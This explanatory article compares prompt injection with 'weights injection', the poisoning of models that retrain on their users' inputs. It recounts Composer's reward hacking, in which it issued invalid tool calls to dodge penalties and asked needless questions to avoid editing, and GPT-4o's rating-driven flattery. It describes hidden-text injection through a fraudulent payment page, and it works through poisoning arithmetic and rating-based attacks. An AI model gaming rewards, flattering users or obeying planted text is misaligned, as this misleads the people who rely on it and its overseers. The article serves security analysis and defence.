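# Weights injection compared with prompt injection as a threat to AI models that learn from their inputs

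## What are weights injection and prompt injection?

Prompt injection and weights injection are two ways for an outsider to turn an AI model against the people who rely on it, using only content that the model takes in. In prompt injection, the hostile content is in the text the model reads when it answers. In weights injection, a model in use takes in hostile content and is changed when its developer later trains it on that content. This can happen only if the model keeps learning after release. Security researchers have worked on prompt injection since 2022. Weights injection was named only in 2026, although the idea is older.

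### Weights and context

A large language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a mathematical function that takes in text and computes what should come next. Its *weights* are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds to any input. Its *context* is the text it processes while answering, including the developer's standing instructions, the conversation so far, and any web page or file it has opened. The context disappears afterwards unless something stores it.

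A model with weights *θ* and context *x* gives the answer *y* = *f*(*θ*, *x*), apart from some randomness in the choice of words. Prompt injection changes only *x*, whereas weights injection changes *θ*, so that even a harmless *x* can produce a bad answer.

The two routes can lead to the same behaviour, as a harmless technique shows. *Prompt Baking* (2024) describes how to train a model so that, without any prompt, it behaves much as the original did with a given prompt in its context. The instruction moves from *x* to *θ*. Here the developer chooses the instruction and trains the model deliberately.

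Most models stop learning once they are released. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) gives the usual order as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Conversations with users then don't change the weights. The developer updates the model separately, by collecting feedback, then training, testing and releasing a new version.

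One reason to freeze a model that could go on improving is to make testing reliable. Evaluators can test the same model that users will get, and the results hold until the next version. The keynote *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025) says that many current methods for evaluating and aligning models assume a single base model that doesn't change.

Quality is another concern. In his blog essay *What's so hard about continuous learning?*, Sean Goedecke argues that the mechanics are easy, since a developer only has to keep feeding new user input through its existing training process. The hard part is making the model better. He thinks training takes constant human supervision and a fair amount of luck, and that a model left to train on its own inputs would probably get worse. He also notes a commercial drawback, which is that whatever a customer's model has learned in six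 months is stored in its weights and may not carry over when a stronger model comes out.

Neural networks also tend to forget, overwriting old knowledge as they take in new. What a model has learned about refusing dangerous requests is stored in the same weights as everything else, and nothing isolates it, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out.

*Continual learning* is training that continues after release, on new data and without starting from scratch. Each round that changes the weights of a model in use is an *update*. A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of the weights at one moment, which a developer can release or go back to. The Oxford piece gives the hypothetical example of a coding assistant whose weights change whenever programmers accept, reject or correct its suggestions, so that after six months it is no longer the model that anyone tested. In January 2026 the piece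 judged that continual learning at scale had not reached the most capable models. There are many possibilities between that example and a fully frozen model, though. Goedecke offers as a guess that OpenAI constantly trains its GPT-5 line in the background, partly on outputs from its own products, and makes releases from the result. If he is right, users' inputs do reach the weights, but in batches.

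### Prompt injection

Prompt injection means placing hostile instructions in a model's context. A user can type them in (direct injection), or they can arrive in something the model reads on a user's behalf, such as a web page, a file or tool output (indirect injection).

The standard example of direct prompt injection dates from 11 September 2022, when Riley Goodside posted a prompt on Twitter that directed GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, to translate an English text into French. The text contained an instruction to ignore those directions and answer "Haha pwned!!". GPT-3 followed that instruction, even when Goodside added a warning to the prompt that the text might contain tricks. Simon Willison (2022) named the attack the next day in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*.

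Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an attack on databases. If a website builds a database command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed as a username, the visitor can type a command instead and get the database to run it. Developers were building products on GPT-3 in much the same way, by joining their own instructions and someone else's text into one string. Passing the command and the visitor's text to the database separately reliably prevents SQL injection, because the text is then never treated as a command. Willison hoped for a similar fix for language models, but by April 2023 he had added a note saying that this was extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture.

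It is less clear who deserves credit for finding the weakness. Four days after Willison's post, Hackaday (2022) also reported that Goodside had demonstrated it and Willison had named it. But Willison pointed readers to an academic paper on the same problem that had just come out, and *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites Perez and Ribeiro (2022) for the direct form. It seems that several people found the weakness in the same year and that Willison's name for it caught on.

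The indirect form has a clearer origin. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) noticed that people had been assuming the attacker was the user. Once a model searches the web or opens email, anyone who can put text where the model will find it can prompt it too. Their example used Bing Chat, Microsoft's GPT-4 assistant, which could read the page open in the Edge browser. Text on the page that the human visitor couldn't see still steered the assistant. The victim has typed nothing unusual and may never learn what the page contained.

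Greshake and colleagues also listed what an attacker might want from prompt injection, including stealing personal data, doctoring summaries and committing fraud by having the assistant recommend a scam site as trustworthy. They compared it with older research on planting backdoors in models and found that prompt injection takes less skill, less money and almost no control over the model. This is a reason to think weights injection is less of a practical threat, since attackers already have a cheaper method for many purposes.

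### Weights injection

The phrase "weights injection" comes from Goedecke's undated essay. He mentions GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released on 5 February 2026, and describes the March 2016 failure of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, as "less than ten years ago". If that count is accurate, he probably wrote the essay in February or March 2026.

Goedecke writes that prompt injection is already a real concern and asks, "How much worse would weights injection be?" He doesn't define the term, but his next paragraph describes an attacker who remotely plants a *backdoor* through continuous learning and can then wait. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when a particular cue, the *trigger*, is present. We can define weights injection more fully as what happens when a deployed model takes in hostile content, its developer trains it on that content, and its weights change as the attacker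 wants. The attacker could also plant a behaviour that needs no trigger, such as a false belief that the model expresses to everyone.

The term "weights injection" is not settled. One blogger coined it, and a search of the research literature for it will miss most of the relevant work. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, published a long taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Its index for generative AI lists direct and indirect prompt injection and several kinds of poisoning, but not weights injection. The established name for the broader threat is *data poisoning*, which covers any corruption of training data. Weights injection is the case where the training data are a deployed model's own inputs. A *poisoned example* is one training item that the attacker has written, elicited or rated.

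Two narrower terms cover parts of the same topic. Feedback poisoning refers to attacks that exploit *preference feedback*, the thumbs up or down that users give to answers and that developers use as a training signal. Attacks against continual learning target models that are updated repeatedly, where a later update might strengthen or erase what an earlier one introduced.

The name "weights injection" is also slightly misleading, because it suggests model poisoning when the attack is data poisoning. NIST defines data poisoning as an attack where the adversary inserts or modifies some of the training samples, and model poisoning as one where the adversary controls the model and its parameters (another word for weights). In weights injection, the attacker alters only the training data, and the developer's own training process then changes the weights.

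NIST also divides attacks by whether they happen at the training stage or the deployment stage. Weights injection involves both, because the attacker acts during deployment, by means open to any user, and the damage occurs in the training that follows. A security team could miss it if one group monitors the live product and another looks after the training data.

Several neighbouring problems are easy to confuse with this one.

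Tampering with a model file counts as model poisoning under NIST's definition. Someone with access to the file alters the weights directly, or a supplier ships a model that already contains a backdoor. The terms are easy to confuse here, because researchers already use "weight poisoning" for backdoors in pre-trained models that other people then build on. The phrase appears in the title of a 2021 paper by Linyang Li and colleagues, cited in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026).

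Poisoning data before a model's first release is much closer to weights injection. An attacker publishes pages, a developer collects them along with the rest of the web, and the model learns from them. Training acts on the weights in the same way, so experiments of this kind count as evidence about weights injection. The circumstances differ because the developer can examine the finished model before release, when it has no users to harm. Once the model is released, an attacker can talk to it, look at its answers, and try again before the next update.

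A user who fine-tunes a private copy of a model, training it further on a smaller set of data, has chosen to change it and usually lives with the result. This can still be dangerous. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites several studies of this risk, including a 2023 paper by Qi and colleagues whose title states that fine-tuning compromises a model's safety even when users do not intend it. In weights injection, by contrast, the attacker changes a model that somebody else operates.

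Sometimes there is no attacker. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes a model that updates on whatever satisfies users. Many people who push back against a refusal have legitimate reasons, so over thousands of conversations the model refuses less and less. From the outside, this could look much like a successful attack.

### One false payment address, two assistants

To illustrate the difference, suppose a small company sells garden equipment and takes payment by bank transfer. A fraudster publishes a web page that looks like a customer notice, claiming that the company has changed banks and giving the fraudster's account as the new one for payments. The fraudster also adds a line of invisible text instructing AI assistants to give these account details to anyone who wants to pay the company.

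Anna has an assistant with frozen weights. She asks it how to pay her invoice, it searches the web, it opens the fraudster's page, and it gives her the false address. This is indirect prompt injection. It reaches Anna, and it reaches anyone else whose assistant happens to open that page, at the moment of opening it. When her conversation ends, the page leaves the context and the weights are what they were that morning. If Anna asks again tomorrow and the assistant finds the company's real site, she gets the right answer. (An assistant that saves notes for itself could carry the false address into later conversations, still with no change to its weights.)

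If someone kept the log of Anna's conversation or the assistant's *trace* (the record of what an agent read, wrote and did during a task), an investigator can find the page there, followed by the wrong answer. The investigator can then give the same text to the same model to see whether the error comes back, and can end the attack by blocking the page.

Ben's assistant comes from a provider that trains its model on what it reads. The assistant opens the same page on the same day, and Ben may get the false address immediately through prompt injection, as Anna did. But the provider also saves the page and the answer, and a few weeks later both go into the data for an update. The page could easily have no usable effect among millions of training items, and the provider may have filtered it out. But suppose the model does learn the false address.

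Carla, whose assistant never opened the page, then asks how to pay the same company. Without searching, her assistant gives the fraudster's account from its weights, as if it were ordinary knowledge. Every customer who asks is exposed from the day the provider releases the new checkpoint until it replaces that checkpoint, even if the fraudster takes the page down.

How far the damage spreads depends on how the provider arranges its updates. If all customers share one set of weights, one poisoned example could in principle affect all of them. Some providers may instead give each customer an *adapter*, a small, removable set of extra weights added to a fixed model. The damage would then affect Ben's company but not Carla's.

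Carla's log doesn't help an investigator, because it holds a normal question and a wrong answer that looks like any other mistake a language model might make. The evidence is in the training data for the update and in the difference between the checkpoints before and after it. The provider has that evidence only if it saved the data and both checkpoints, and it would still have to work out which items in the update caused the wrong answer.

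The invisible line on the page also works differently in the two cases. Anna's assistant treated it as an instruction and followed it. Training instead makes the model more likely to produce the kind of output that the training examples contain or the ratings favour. A plain false statement, or a saved conversation containing the false address, might therefore have produced Carla's wrong answer just as well. A defence that filters for commands addressed to an AI would miss both.

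### What the attacker can and cannot do

The attacker who matters for weights injection is an outsider, like the fraudster in the example. An outsider can submit inputs to the model, publish pages it may read, and rate its answers, and may open many accounts or write many pages to do so. Outsiders have no access to the training system, so they cannot edit the weights, change the training code or the provider's filters, or decide which inputs the provider keeps.

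In NIST's terms, this attacker can query the model and may come to control a small part of the training data, plus some of the labels where ratings serve as labels. The provider still controls the model and the source code. An employee who corrupts an update from inside is also a serious threat to any AI company, but a separate one that needs different defences.

Researchers who measure poisoning often start by bypassing these limits. They place a fixed number of poisoned examples directly in the training set and see what the model does afterwards. This tests only the second half of the attack, so a high *attack success rate* (the share of test cases in which the model does what the attacker wanted) doesn't show whether an outsider could have got those examples past the provider's selection and into the update.

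## Which deployed models learn from their inputs, and what has gone wrong?

Many providers that train on what their users type, open or rate do so slowly, in batches that go into the next release. The fastest deployed systems with a public description belong to Cursor, a company that makes a code editor. In 2025 and 2026 it described retraining models on its users' behaviour and releasing the results several times a day. Some research prototypes are faster still. A longer delay before release gives the provider more time to spot a problem in the data and makes an attacker wait longer to learn whether an attempt worked.

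### Months: chat logs and ratings

Frontier models, the most capable ones on the market, had frozen weights in early 2026, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. A chatbot that seems to remember a user from last week can do so because it has access to a separate database of stored chat information. This still seems true at the end of 2026, and no major developer appears to have announced a frontier model whose weights change while people use it.

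Companies can still use conversations to train their next release if their terms allow it. In 2025, OpenAI's terms let it train on conversations from the consumer version of ChatGPT unless the user opted out, but excluded business customers' conversations by default. Anthropic began asking consumer users of Claude for similar permission in August 2025. Even when its terms allow training, a company might use only a small filtered sample of the conversations, only users' ratings, or nothing, and companies rarely publish which.

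Cursor trained Grok 4.5 jointly with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and reports that the training included trillions of tokens (word fragments) of Cursor data, covering a wide range of users' interactions with code and software tools. People's activity in a code editor therefore helped train a general model that also handles law and finance. Cursor doesn't say how long a user's action took to affect Grok, but for a model of that size it was probably months.

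### Hours: Cursor's Tab and Composer

Cursor's Tab model predicts what a programmer will do next and suggests it. The programmer accepts the suggestion by pressing the Tab key. The model was handling over 400 million requests a day when Jain (2025) published *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, which explains how Cursor trains it on those key presses. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to repeat those that earned more.

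Jain gives a simplified version of the reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

which is positive only when *p* is above 25%. A model that maximises this reward will therefore make a suggestion when it has at least a one in four chance of acceptance, and otherwise stay out of the way. The real reward also takes account of the length of the suggestion and of jumps to other places in the code. The model that came out of this made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

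When Jain wrote, Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a checkpoint and collect the data for the next step. At 400 million requests a day, that is 25 to 33 million requests, although only some of them would produce a suggestion that Cursor could train on. The cycle is this short because the calculation that turns rewards into weight changes is valid only for suggestions that the current model made. Each time the weights change, Cursor has to release the new checkpoint to users to get fresh data. This pushes a developer towards shorter cycles, which leave less time for anyone to inspect the data.

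Composer, Cursor's coding agent, is a more worrying target than Tab. It reads files, runs terminal commands and edits code on a user's behalf, and some of the files in a typical software project come from strangers. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, reported in March 2026 that Cursor was applying a similar approach to it. The full cycle took about five hours:

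1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current checkpoint.
2. It turns the users' responses into rewards.
3. It calculates how to adjust all the model's weights in line with those rewards, and makes the change.
4. It runs the new version through a set of tests, including its own CursorBench, to check that nothing has become significantly worse.
5. If the results are good, it releases the checkpoint, and users' responses to that version feed the next round.

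The third step changes the main weights, which all users of that checkpoint share. The fourth is the only step in the published description where Cursor could stop a bad update before it reaches customers, and its stated purpose is to catch drops in performance.

The benefits look real but modest. In a comparison between groups of users, the retrained Composer 1.5 produced edits that stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often. Users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and delays fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error. They say that the training signal is noisy and needs large batches to show progress. This is mildly good for security, because one unusual user would presumably have too little effect to stand out from the noise.

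Cursor also describes two cases of reward hacking, where a model earns a good score without doing what its designers wanted. In the first case, Cursor originally discarded any example in which Composer issued an invalid tool call (tool calls are requests to read a file or run a command). A failed task normally earned a negative reward, but Composer avoided that penalty if the task included an invalid call. It therefore learned to issue invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by keeping those examples and counting them as failures.

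In the second, subtler case, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it could avoid penalties by not writing code. Composer started asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Cursor wants it to ask when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward discouraged unnecessary questions, and the rate of editing would have dropped sharply without a correction. Cursor's staff noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

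Nobody attacked Composer in either case, but the first shows how much can depend on a data-handling rule that a security team probably wouldn't think to review. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users provide some protection. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, while people trying to get work done will notice and object, so each hack becomes something like a bug report. This seems right for accidents, but it relies on users being honest. If someone accepts bad code on purpose, the training process has no obvious way to distinguish that false report of satisfaction from a real one.

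According to Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, the company doesn't train on the data of customers who switch on Privacy Mode, but may train its models on the code, prompts and editor actions of those who switch it off. ConductAtlas, an archive of company terms, recorded the same permission on 9 September 2026. It is less certain how many people this permission covers. In the Cursor forum thread *Grok-Code-Fast-1 Data Retention/Training Policy (Free Period)*, a user quotes a claim from the company's security page that more than half of all users have Privacy Mode on.

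Privacy Mode does little against weights injection. An attacker can leave it off, and a customer who turns it on keeps their own code out of the training data but presumably still gets the checkpoint trained on other people's data.

### Does Cursor still do this?

Cursor probably still uses real-time learning from users in some form, but it hasn't confirmed this since March. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, describes training on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2 and does not mention real-time learning from users. This omission is weak evidence that Cursor has stopped, because the post covers how Cursor built the model, and real-time learning would be additional training.

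By 8 July 2026, Cursor had removed its documentation for Composer 1.5, the version in the published comparison, and for Composer 2, according to the changelog in Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026). In an August help page, Cursor said it was not retiring Composer and recommended it for everyday coding. SpaceX completed its purchase of the company on 14 August, as Cursor (2026) announced, and the editor's name changed to Grok Build on 30 November, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).

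Cursor built Composer 2 and 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The company behind Cursor has told US lawmakers that it plans to explore phasing out Chinese models, according to Asianet Newsable's *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Considers Dropping Chinese AI Models*. If it phases them out, Composer will face the drawback Goedecke described, because what its weights have learned from users' feedback may not carry over to a new base model. Anything an attacker had planted in the weights may not carry over either.

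### Minutes or less: research systems

OpenClaw-RL, from researchers at Princeton University, trains an agent while it is in use. It is named after OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent made by a separate team. The Decoder's *OpenClaw-RL trains AI agents "simply by talking"* describes four components that run at the same time without waiting for each other: one answers the user, one manages the software environments, one judges earlier answers, and one changes the weights. New weights go live without interrupting the conversation.

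The judging component evaluates each answer or action by what happens next. If the user asks the same question again, the answer was probably bad, and if an automated test passes, the action probably worked. In the simpler of two training methods, an evaluation model labels each action good, bad or neutral, and the label becomes the reward.

The other method uses what the user wrote. Suppose the user replies, "You should have checked the file first." An evaluation model condenses this into a hint of one to three sentences and adds it to the original request. The agent's model then calculates how likely each token of its old answer would have been with the hint included, and training moves the weights towards those likelihoods. This is close to *Prompt Baking*, except that the text comes from whoever is talking to the agent rather than from the developer. Cursor used a related technique for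 Composer 2.5 but wrote the hints itself, which is much safer.

OpenClaw-RL changed a model's behavior quickly in a small test. The researchers used Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with another language model playing the user. One simulated user was a student who wanted homework help that didn't read like AI writing. With both methods combined, a score for how well the agent suited this student rose from 0.17 to 0.76 after eight training steps. With a simulated teacher who wanted friendly, specific feedback, the score rose from 0.22 to 0.90. In the student test, the simpler method alone reached only 0.25. The hint method alone was also at 0.25 after eight steps but reached 0.72 after sixteen.

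These are changes of style in an agent adapting to one cooperative user, so they are weak evidence of whether a stranger could plant something harmful. But they show that a few dozen interactions can visibly change a small model when its training concentrates on them. OpenClaw-RL can also learn from tool results and terminal output, which an outsider may have written without talking to the agent.

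SEAL, short for "self-adapting LLMs", is a method from MIT that lets a model learn from documents. MIT EECS's *Teaching large language models how to absorb new knowledge* compares it to a student making study sheets. The model rewrites a passage and its implications in several ways, tries training on each version, and tests itself to see which helped most. It then updates its weights with the best one. SEAL improved question-answering accuracy by nearly 15% and raised the success rate on some skill-learning tasks by more than 50%. If a passage were false, the model would presumably write out the falsehood and its implications and train on them.

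SEAL slowly gets worse at earlier tasks, and this forgetting seriously limits its practical use. Adam Zweiger, one of the lead authors, says that fully deployed self-adapting models "are still far off".

Other researchers leave the main model unchanged and turn each document into an adapter. In *Generative Adapter* (2024), Tong Chen and colleagues trained a second network that reads a text and outputs a matching adapter in a single pass. The main model can then answer questions about the text without having it in context. Adapters are ordinarily trained on examples, and companies already sell this as a service. Google lets Vertex AI customers adapt its Gemini models this way, and Transformer compares the memory each adapter needs to that of one short phone video. A bad document would damage only the adapter made from it, and a provider could delete that adapter.

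Google Research's Titans design, first published in December 2024, attaches a small memory module to a frozen core model. The module updates its own weights in real time whenever it receives surprising input, so nobody can review the data before the weights change. How much this matters depends on whether the module's changes last beyond one session and whether users share them.

### Will the big models start learning in use?

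People in the field disagree about how hard continual learning will be to achieve and whether it is necessary. The publication Transformer collected several views. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in June 2025 that the lack of continual learning was a huge problem that would take more than a few years to solve, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, later agreed with him. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in August 2025 that there was some evidence the problem was easier than it looked. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that a satisfying solution would arrive in 2026, but no announced product seems to have one so far.

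The case for letting models learn during use is mostly about data. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel says that 30% to 50% of an AI company's computing power goes to serving users, and that almost none of this work improves the model. Yet a model encounters the problems specific to a workplace only in real use.

He also thinks current training methods work well for tasks like programming, where a developer can run thousands of attempts at the same task in a resettable simulation. They are less well suited to election campaigns or court cases, which can't be rerun and may take months to produce a result. Jackson and colleagues had a smaller version of this problem at Cursor, where they found a user's computer much easier to simulate than the user.

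Some people expect bigger models and longer contexts to be enough without continual learning. Patel, who disagrees, describes the argument that if an employee needs six months to become useful, those six months of experience might one day fit in a model's context. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, calls continual learning a distraction for clever people and thinks continued scaling will produce something indistinguishable from human learning. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doesn't think models need continual learning to transform the world. Patel objects that a context cannot keep growing with every user and every lesson, and that human learning involves compressing experience, which he thinks helps people to generalise.

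Transformer regards frozen weights as a good thing for now, because bad actors could easily make a model racist if it updated every time it got feedback. Prompt injection and hostile entries in stored notes will remain the main worry if long contexts turn out to be enough, but if Patel is right, far more systems will work like Composer.

### What has gone wrong so far

The clearest malicious case involves Gmail's spam filter, which learns partly from users who mark messages as spam or not spam. In 2018 Elie Bursztein, who led Google's anti-abuse research, wrote that some of the most advanced spam groups regularly reported huge amounts of spam as legitimate to mislead the filter. He counted at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. These attacks used the route that matters here, with ordinary accounts sending false ratings to a system that trains on them.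 But Bursztein described them as attempts, and sorting messages is a much simpler job than a language model's.

Microsoft's Tay is the most famous case, but a much less clear one. Microsoft put the chatbot on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after it had posted racist and abusive messages. Peter Lee, a vice president at Microsoft, blamed a coordinated attack by some users, who had exploited a vulnerability that he didn't describe. Reporters noticed that Tay would repeat whatever a user told it to repeat, which accounts for some of the worst posts and requires no learning. Tay also posted offensive replies that nobody had dictated. These might have come from something it had learned that day, its original training data, or the current conversation, and Microsoft did not explain which. It is therefore unclear whether the attack changed any weights, and people who cite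 Tay as a case of poisoned training are assuming a mechanism that Microsoft never confirmed.

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that accidentally made it flatter users and encourage bad ideas. The company began to withdraw the update three days later. OpenAI explained on 2 May that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, OpenAI thought that this and other changes had together weakened the reward that had limited flattery. Before the release, the model had done well in standard tests and a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

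There was no attacker, and the millions of people who pressed the buttons were mostly giving honest opinions. The incident is still the best public evidence that ordinary users' ratings can help change a leading chatbot's behaviour for everyone, and that a large developer's release tests can miss the change. Composer's two reward hacks were smaller accidents of the same kind.

Other claims concern text planted on the web in the hope that future models will learn from it. ExecutiveGov, a US trade news site, relays the best-known claim, in which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* described a coordinated attempt by the Pravda network to get AI models to reproduce propaganda. The network is a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts. Follow-up research by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab found that popular chatbots cite websites associated with it.

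The campaign looks deliberate, but its effect on weights is unclear. A chatbot that cites a web page has usually just found it through search, which puts the text in the context and may leave the weights unchanged. To show that the network had altered a model's weights, researchers would need to find the propaganda in answers given with search switched off, and then show that the model learned it from the network's pages rather than from the many other sources of the same claims.

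ExecutiveGov also reports that an attacker can plant a backdoor in a model of any size by posting just 250 poisoned documents online. This overstates the underlying experiment, because the researchers put the documents into the training data themselves.

There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of an outsider maliciously changing a deployed language model's weights through its inputs. This is only modestly reassuring, because very few deployed models have learned from their users within hours, the ones that did are recent, and a company that discovered a poisoned update would have little reason to announce it.

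## How does hostile content change a model's weights?

A poisoned example changes a model's weights in the same way as any other training example. The training algorithm measures how far the model's output is from a target, calculates a small change to the weights that would bring the output closer to it, and applies that change. The algorithm does not check whether the example is true or who wrote it.

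### One training step

The *loss* is a number that measures how badly a model does on an example. For text that the model learns to imitate, it is usually −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigns to that text. The loss is zero when *p* is 1 and grows as *p* falls.

The *gradient* of the loss is a list with one entry for each weight. Each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Training therefore moves each weight in the opposite direction:

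new weights = old weights − step size × gradient of the loss

In symbols, *θ*′ = *θ* − *η*∇*L*(*a*), where *a* is the training example and *η* is the step size, a small number the developer chooses. One update to a deployed model can consist of thousands of these steps.

### Why a step on one question changes the answer to another

A model answers every question with the same weights, so a step on one example also changes its answers to others. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, worked out by how much. Let *a* be an example that the attacker has supplied. Let *b* be a question that somebody else will ask, paired with the false answer that the attacker wants. For a small step,

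change in loss on *b* ≈ −*η* ∇*L*(*a*) · ∇*L*(*b*)

The dot stands for the *inner product*, calculated by multiplying the two gradients entry by entry and adding the results. If it is positive, training on either example changes the weights in similar ways, so a step on *a* makes the false answer to *b* more likely. If it is negative, the step makes that answer less likely, and if it is close to zero, the step barely changes its likelihood.

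In the example of the garden company, *a* could be the saved page with the fraudster's account number, and *b* could be Carla's question about paying the company, answered with that number. Both involve the same company, purpose and account number, so their gradients probably overlap a lot. The gradient from a question about pruning roses probably overlaps little with either.

This formula is a first-order approximation, so it ignores effects proportional to the square of the step size. Garima and colleagues tested it on a network with only 240,000 weights that recognises handwritten digits, and found a correlation of 0.978 between the predicted and actual changes in loss. For language models, *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports that the pattern of influence between examples changes in size during fine-tuning but keeps a stable direction. The formula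 is therefore decent at predicting which answers an attack will affect, but worse at predicting how far those answers will move after thousands of steps.

*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) shows that a training example's influence depends on the prediction gap as well as similarity. The prediction gap is how far the model's current output on the example is from the target. If the model already gives the target answer with near certainty, the gap is almost zero and another copy of the example teaches it almost nothing.

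### A toy example

Suppose a model can give only two answers to a question, one true and one false. Let *p* be the probability of the false answer and *z* = log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) its log-odds. At the start, *z* = −3, so *p* is about 4.7%. For simplicity, treat *z* as the only weight involved.

An attacker supplies training examples that give a false answer. Let *p* be the probability the model assigns to that answer, initially 0.05, and let *z* be the corresponding log-odds. The loss on each example is −log *p*, and its gradient with respect to *z* is −(1 − *p*). With a step size of 0.1, each example therefore adds 0.1 × (1 − *p*) to *z*. The first adds 0.095, and the increases get smaller as the false answer becomes more likely.

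| Poisoned examples | Log-odds | Chance of the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3.00 | 4.7% |
| 10 | −2.07 | 11% |
| 20 | −1.23 | 23% |
| 30 | −0.52 | 37% |
| 40 | 0.04 | 51% |
| 80 | 1.33 | 79% |

About 40 examples are enough to make the false answer as likely as the true one.

Most of the training data will be about other questions, and it does little to undo the attack. In the toy example, every question has its own log-odds, so the inner product between different questions is zero and even a million clean examples on other questions would not move the target's log-odds. Real questions overlap a little. Suppose a clean example has a 1% overlap with the target question and the model already gives it the right answer 95% of the time. That example can move the target's log-odds by at most 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.00005. Undoing the attacker's shift of 3 would take at least 60,000 such examples,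 all pushing in the same direction. This helps explain how an attack could need roughly the same number of poisoned examples whatever the size of the dataset, as *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports.

Clean examples on the same question counteract the attack. Each one lowers the log-odds by 0.1 × *p*. At the start this is only 0.005, about a twentieth of what a poisoned example adds, because the model already gets the question right and there is little to correct. The effect of each clean example grows as the false answer becomes more likely, and at 50% it equals that of a poisoned example. With 40 clean examples alongside the 40 poisoned ones, the probability of the false answer reaches about 36%, and further pairs only bring it closer to 50%.

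More generally, if a fraction *q* of the examples on this question are poisoned, the pushes balance when *q*(1 − *p*) = (1 − *q*)*p*, which gives *p* = *q*. With nine clean examples for every poisoned one, the probability of the false answer settles at about 10%. An attacker would therefore find it much easier to change the model's answer about the bank details of a small company that few people ask about than its answer about the capital of France.

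The shrinking gap also limits an attacker who trains the model on a neighbouring question. Suppose the two questions overlap by half and both start at −3. The target moves half as far as the neighbour, so moving the target to 0 requires moving the neighbour from −3 to +3. This takes about 260 examples, rather than the 80 one might expect, because most of the later examples repeat what the model has already learned.

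### What the toy leaves out

A real model has billions of weights, and each example changes many of them. An answer also has many tokens, each with its own gradient. A poisoned example can therefore affect answers the attacker never thought about, and clean training on a different topic might strengthen or weaken the false answer in ways nobody could predict from the topic alone.

Developers also average the gradients of a batch of examples before each step, so each example in a batch of 1,000 contributes a thousandth of the step, as Garima and colleagues show. In the toy, one poisoned example in that batch would add about 0.0001 to the log-odds instead of 0.095. But developers often use larger steps with larger batches, and may go through the same data several times. Many also use training methods that rescale the gradient for each weight, which changes the formula. The figure of 40 is therefore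 not an estimate for any real model.

Many training methods also penalise drift from the old model. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026), the penalty grows as the weights move away from their original values. Methods that learn from ratings often compare the new model's probability for an answer with the old model's. If a penalty of 0.25 × (*z* + 3)² is added to the loss in the toy model, the false answer's probability levels off at about 20%, even if every example is poisoned. But a true fact that started at 4.7% would level off at the same point, so a developer who wants the model to learn can't set the penalty very high.

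Goedecke gives a reason to doubt that a few examples would change a model much. Companies that fine-tuned models on their own code found that the models still didn't understand it, and he suggests that each item may be too small to matter. This is a fair objection to ambitious attacks but is weaker against narrow ones, since understanding a codebase takes thousands of connected facts and a fraudster needs the model to learn only one account number.

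### What the attacker controls

Attackers have the most control when the developer trains the model to imitate text the attackers wrote, because they choose every word of the target, as in the toy example. The text could come from a web page, a user's message or an agent's saved trace. *LLM Security* (2025) also describes attackers contributing poisoned instructions to crowd-sourced training data.

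If the developer trains on ratings, an attacker chooses the question and the rating, but the model writes the answer. In a simple version, the step is

new weights = old weights + step size × rating × gradient of log *p*(answer)

where the rating is +1 or −1. An attacker can only reinforce answers that the model actually gives. At 4.7%, someone who simply asked the question would need about 840 attempts to collect 40 false answers to approve. The attacker therefore needs a prompt that makes the false answer more common while staying close to the target question. It shouldn't produce the false answer every time, because the gap would then be zero, as Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) note in *LLM Hypnosis*, an MIT experiment that planted false claims through ratings.

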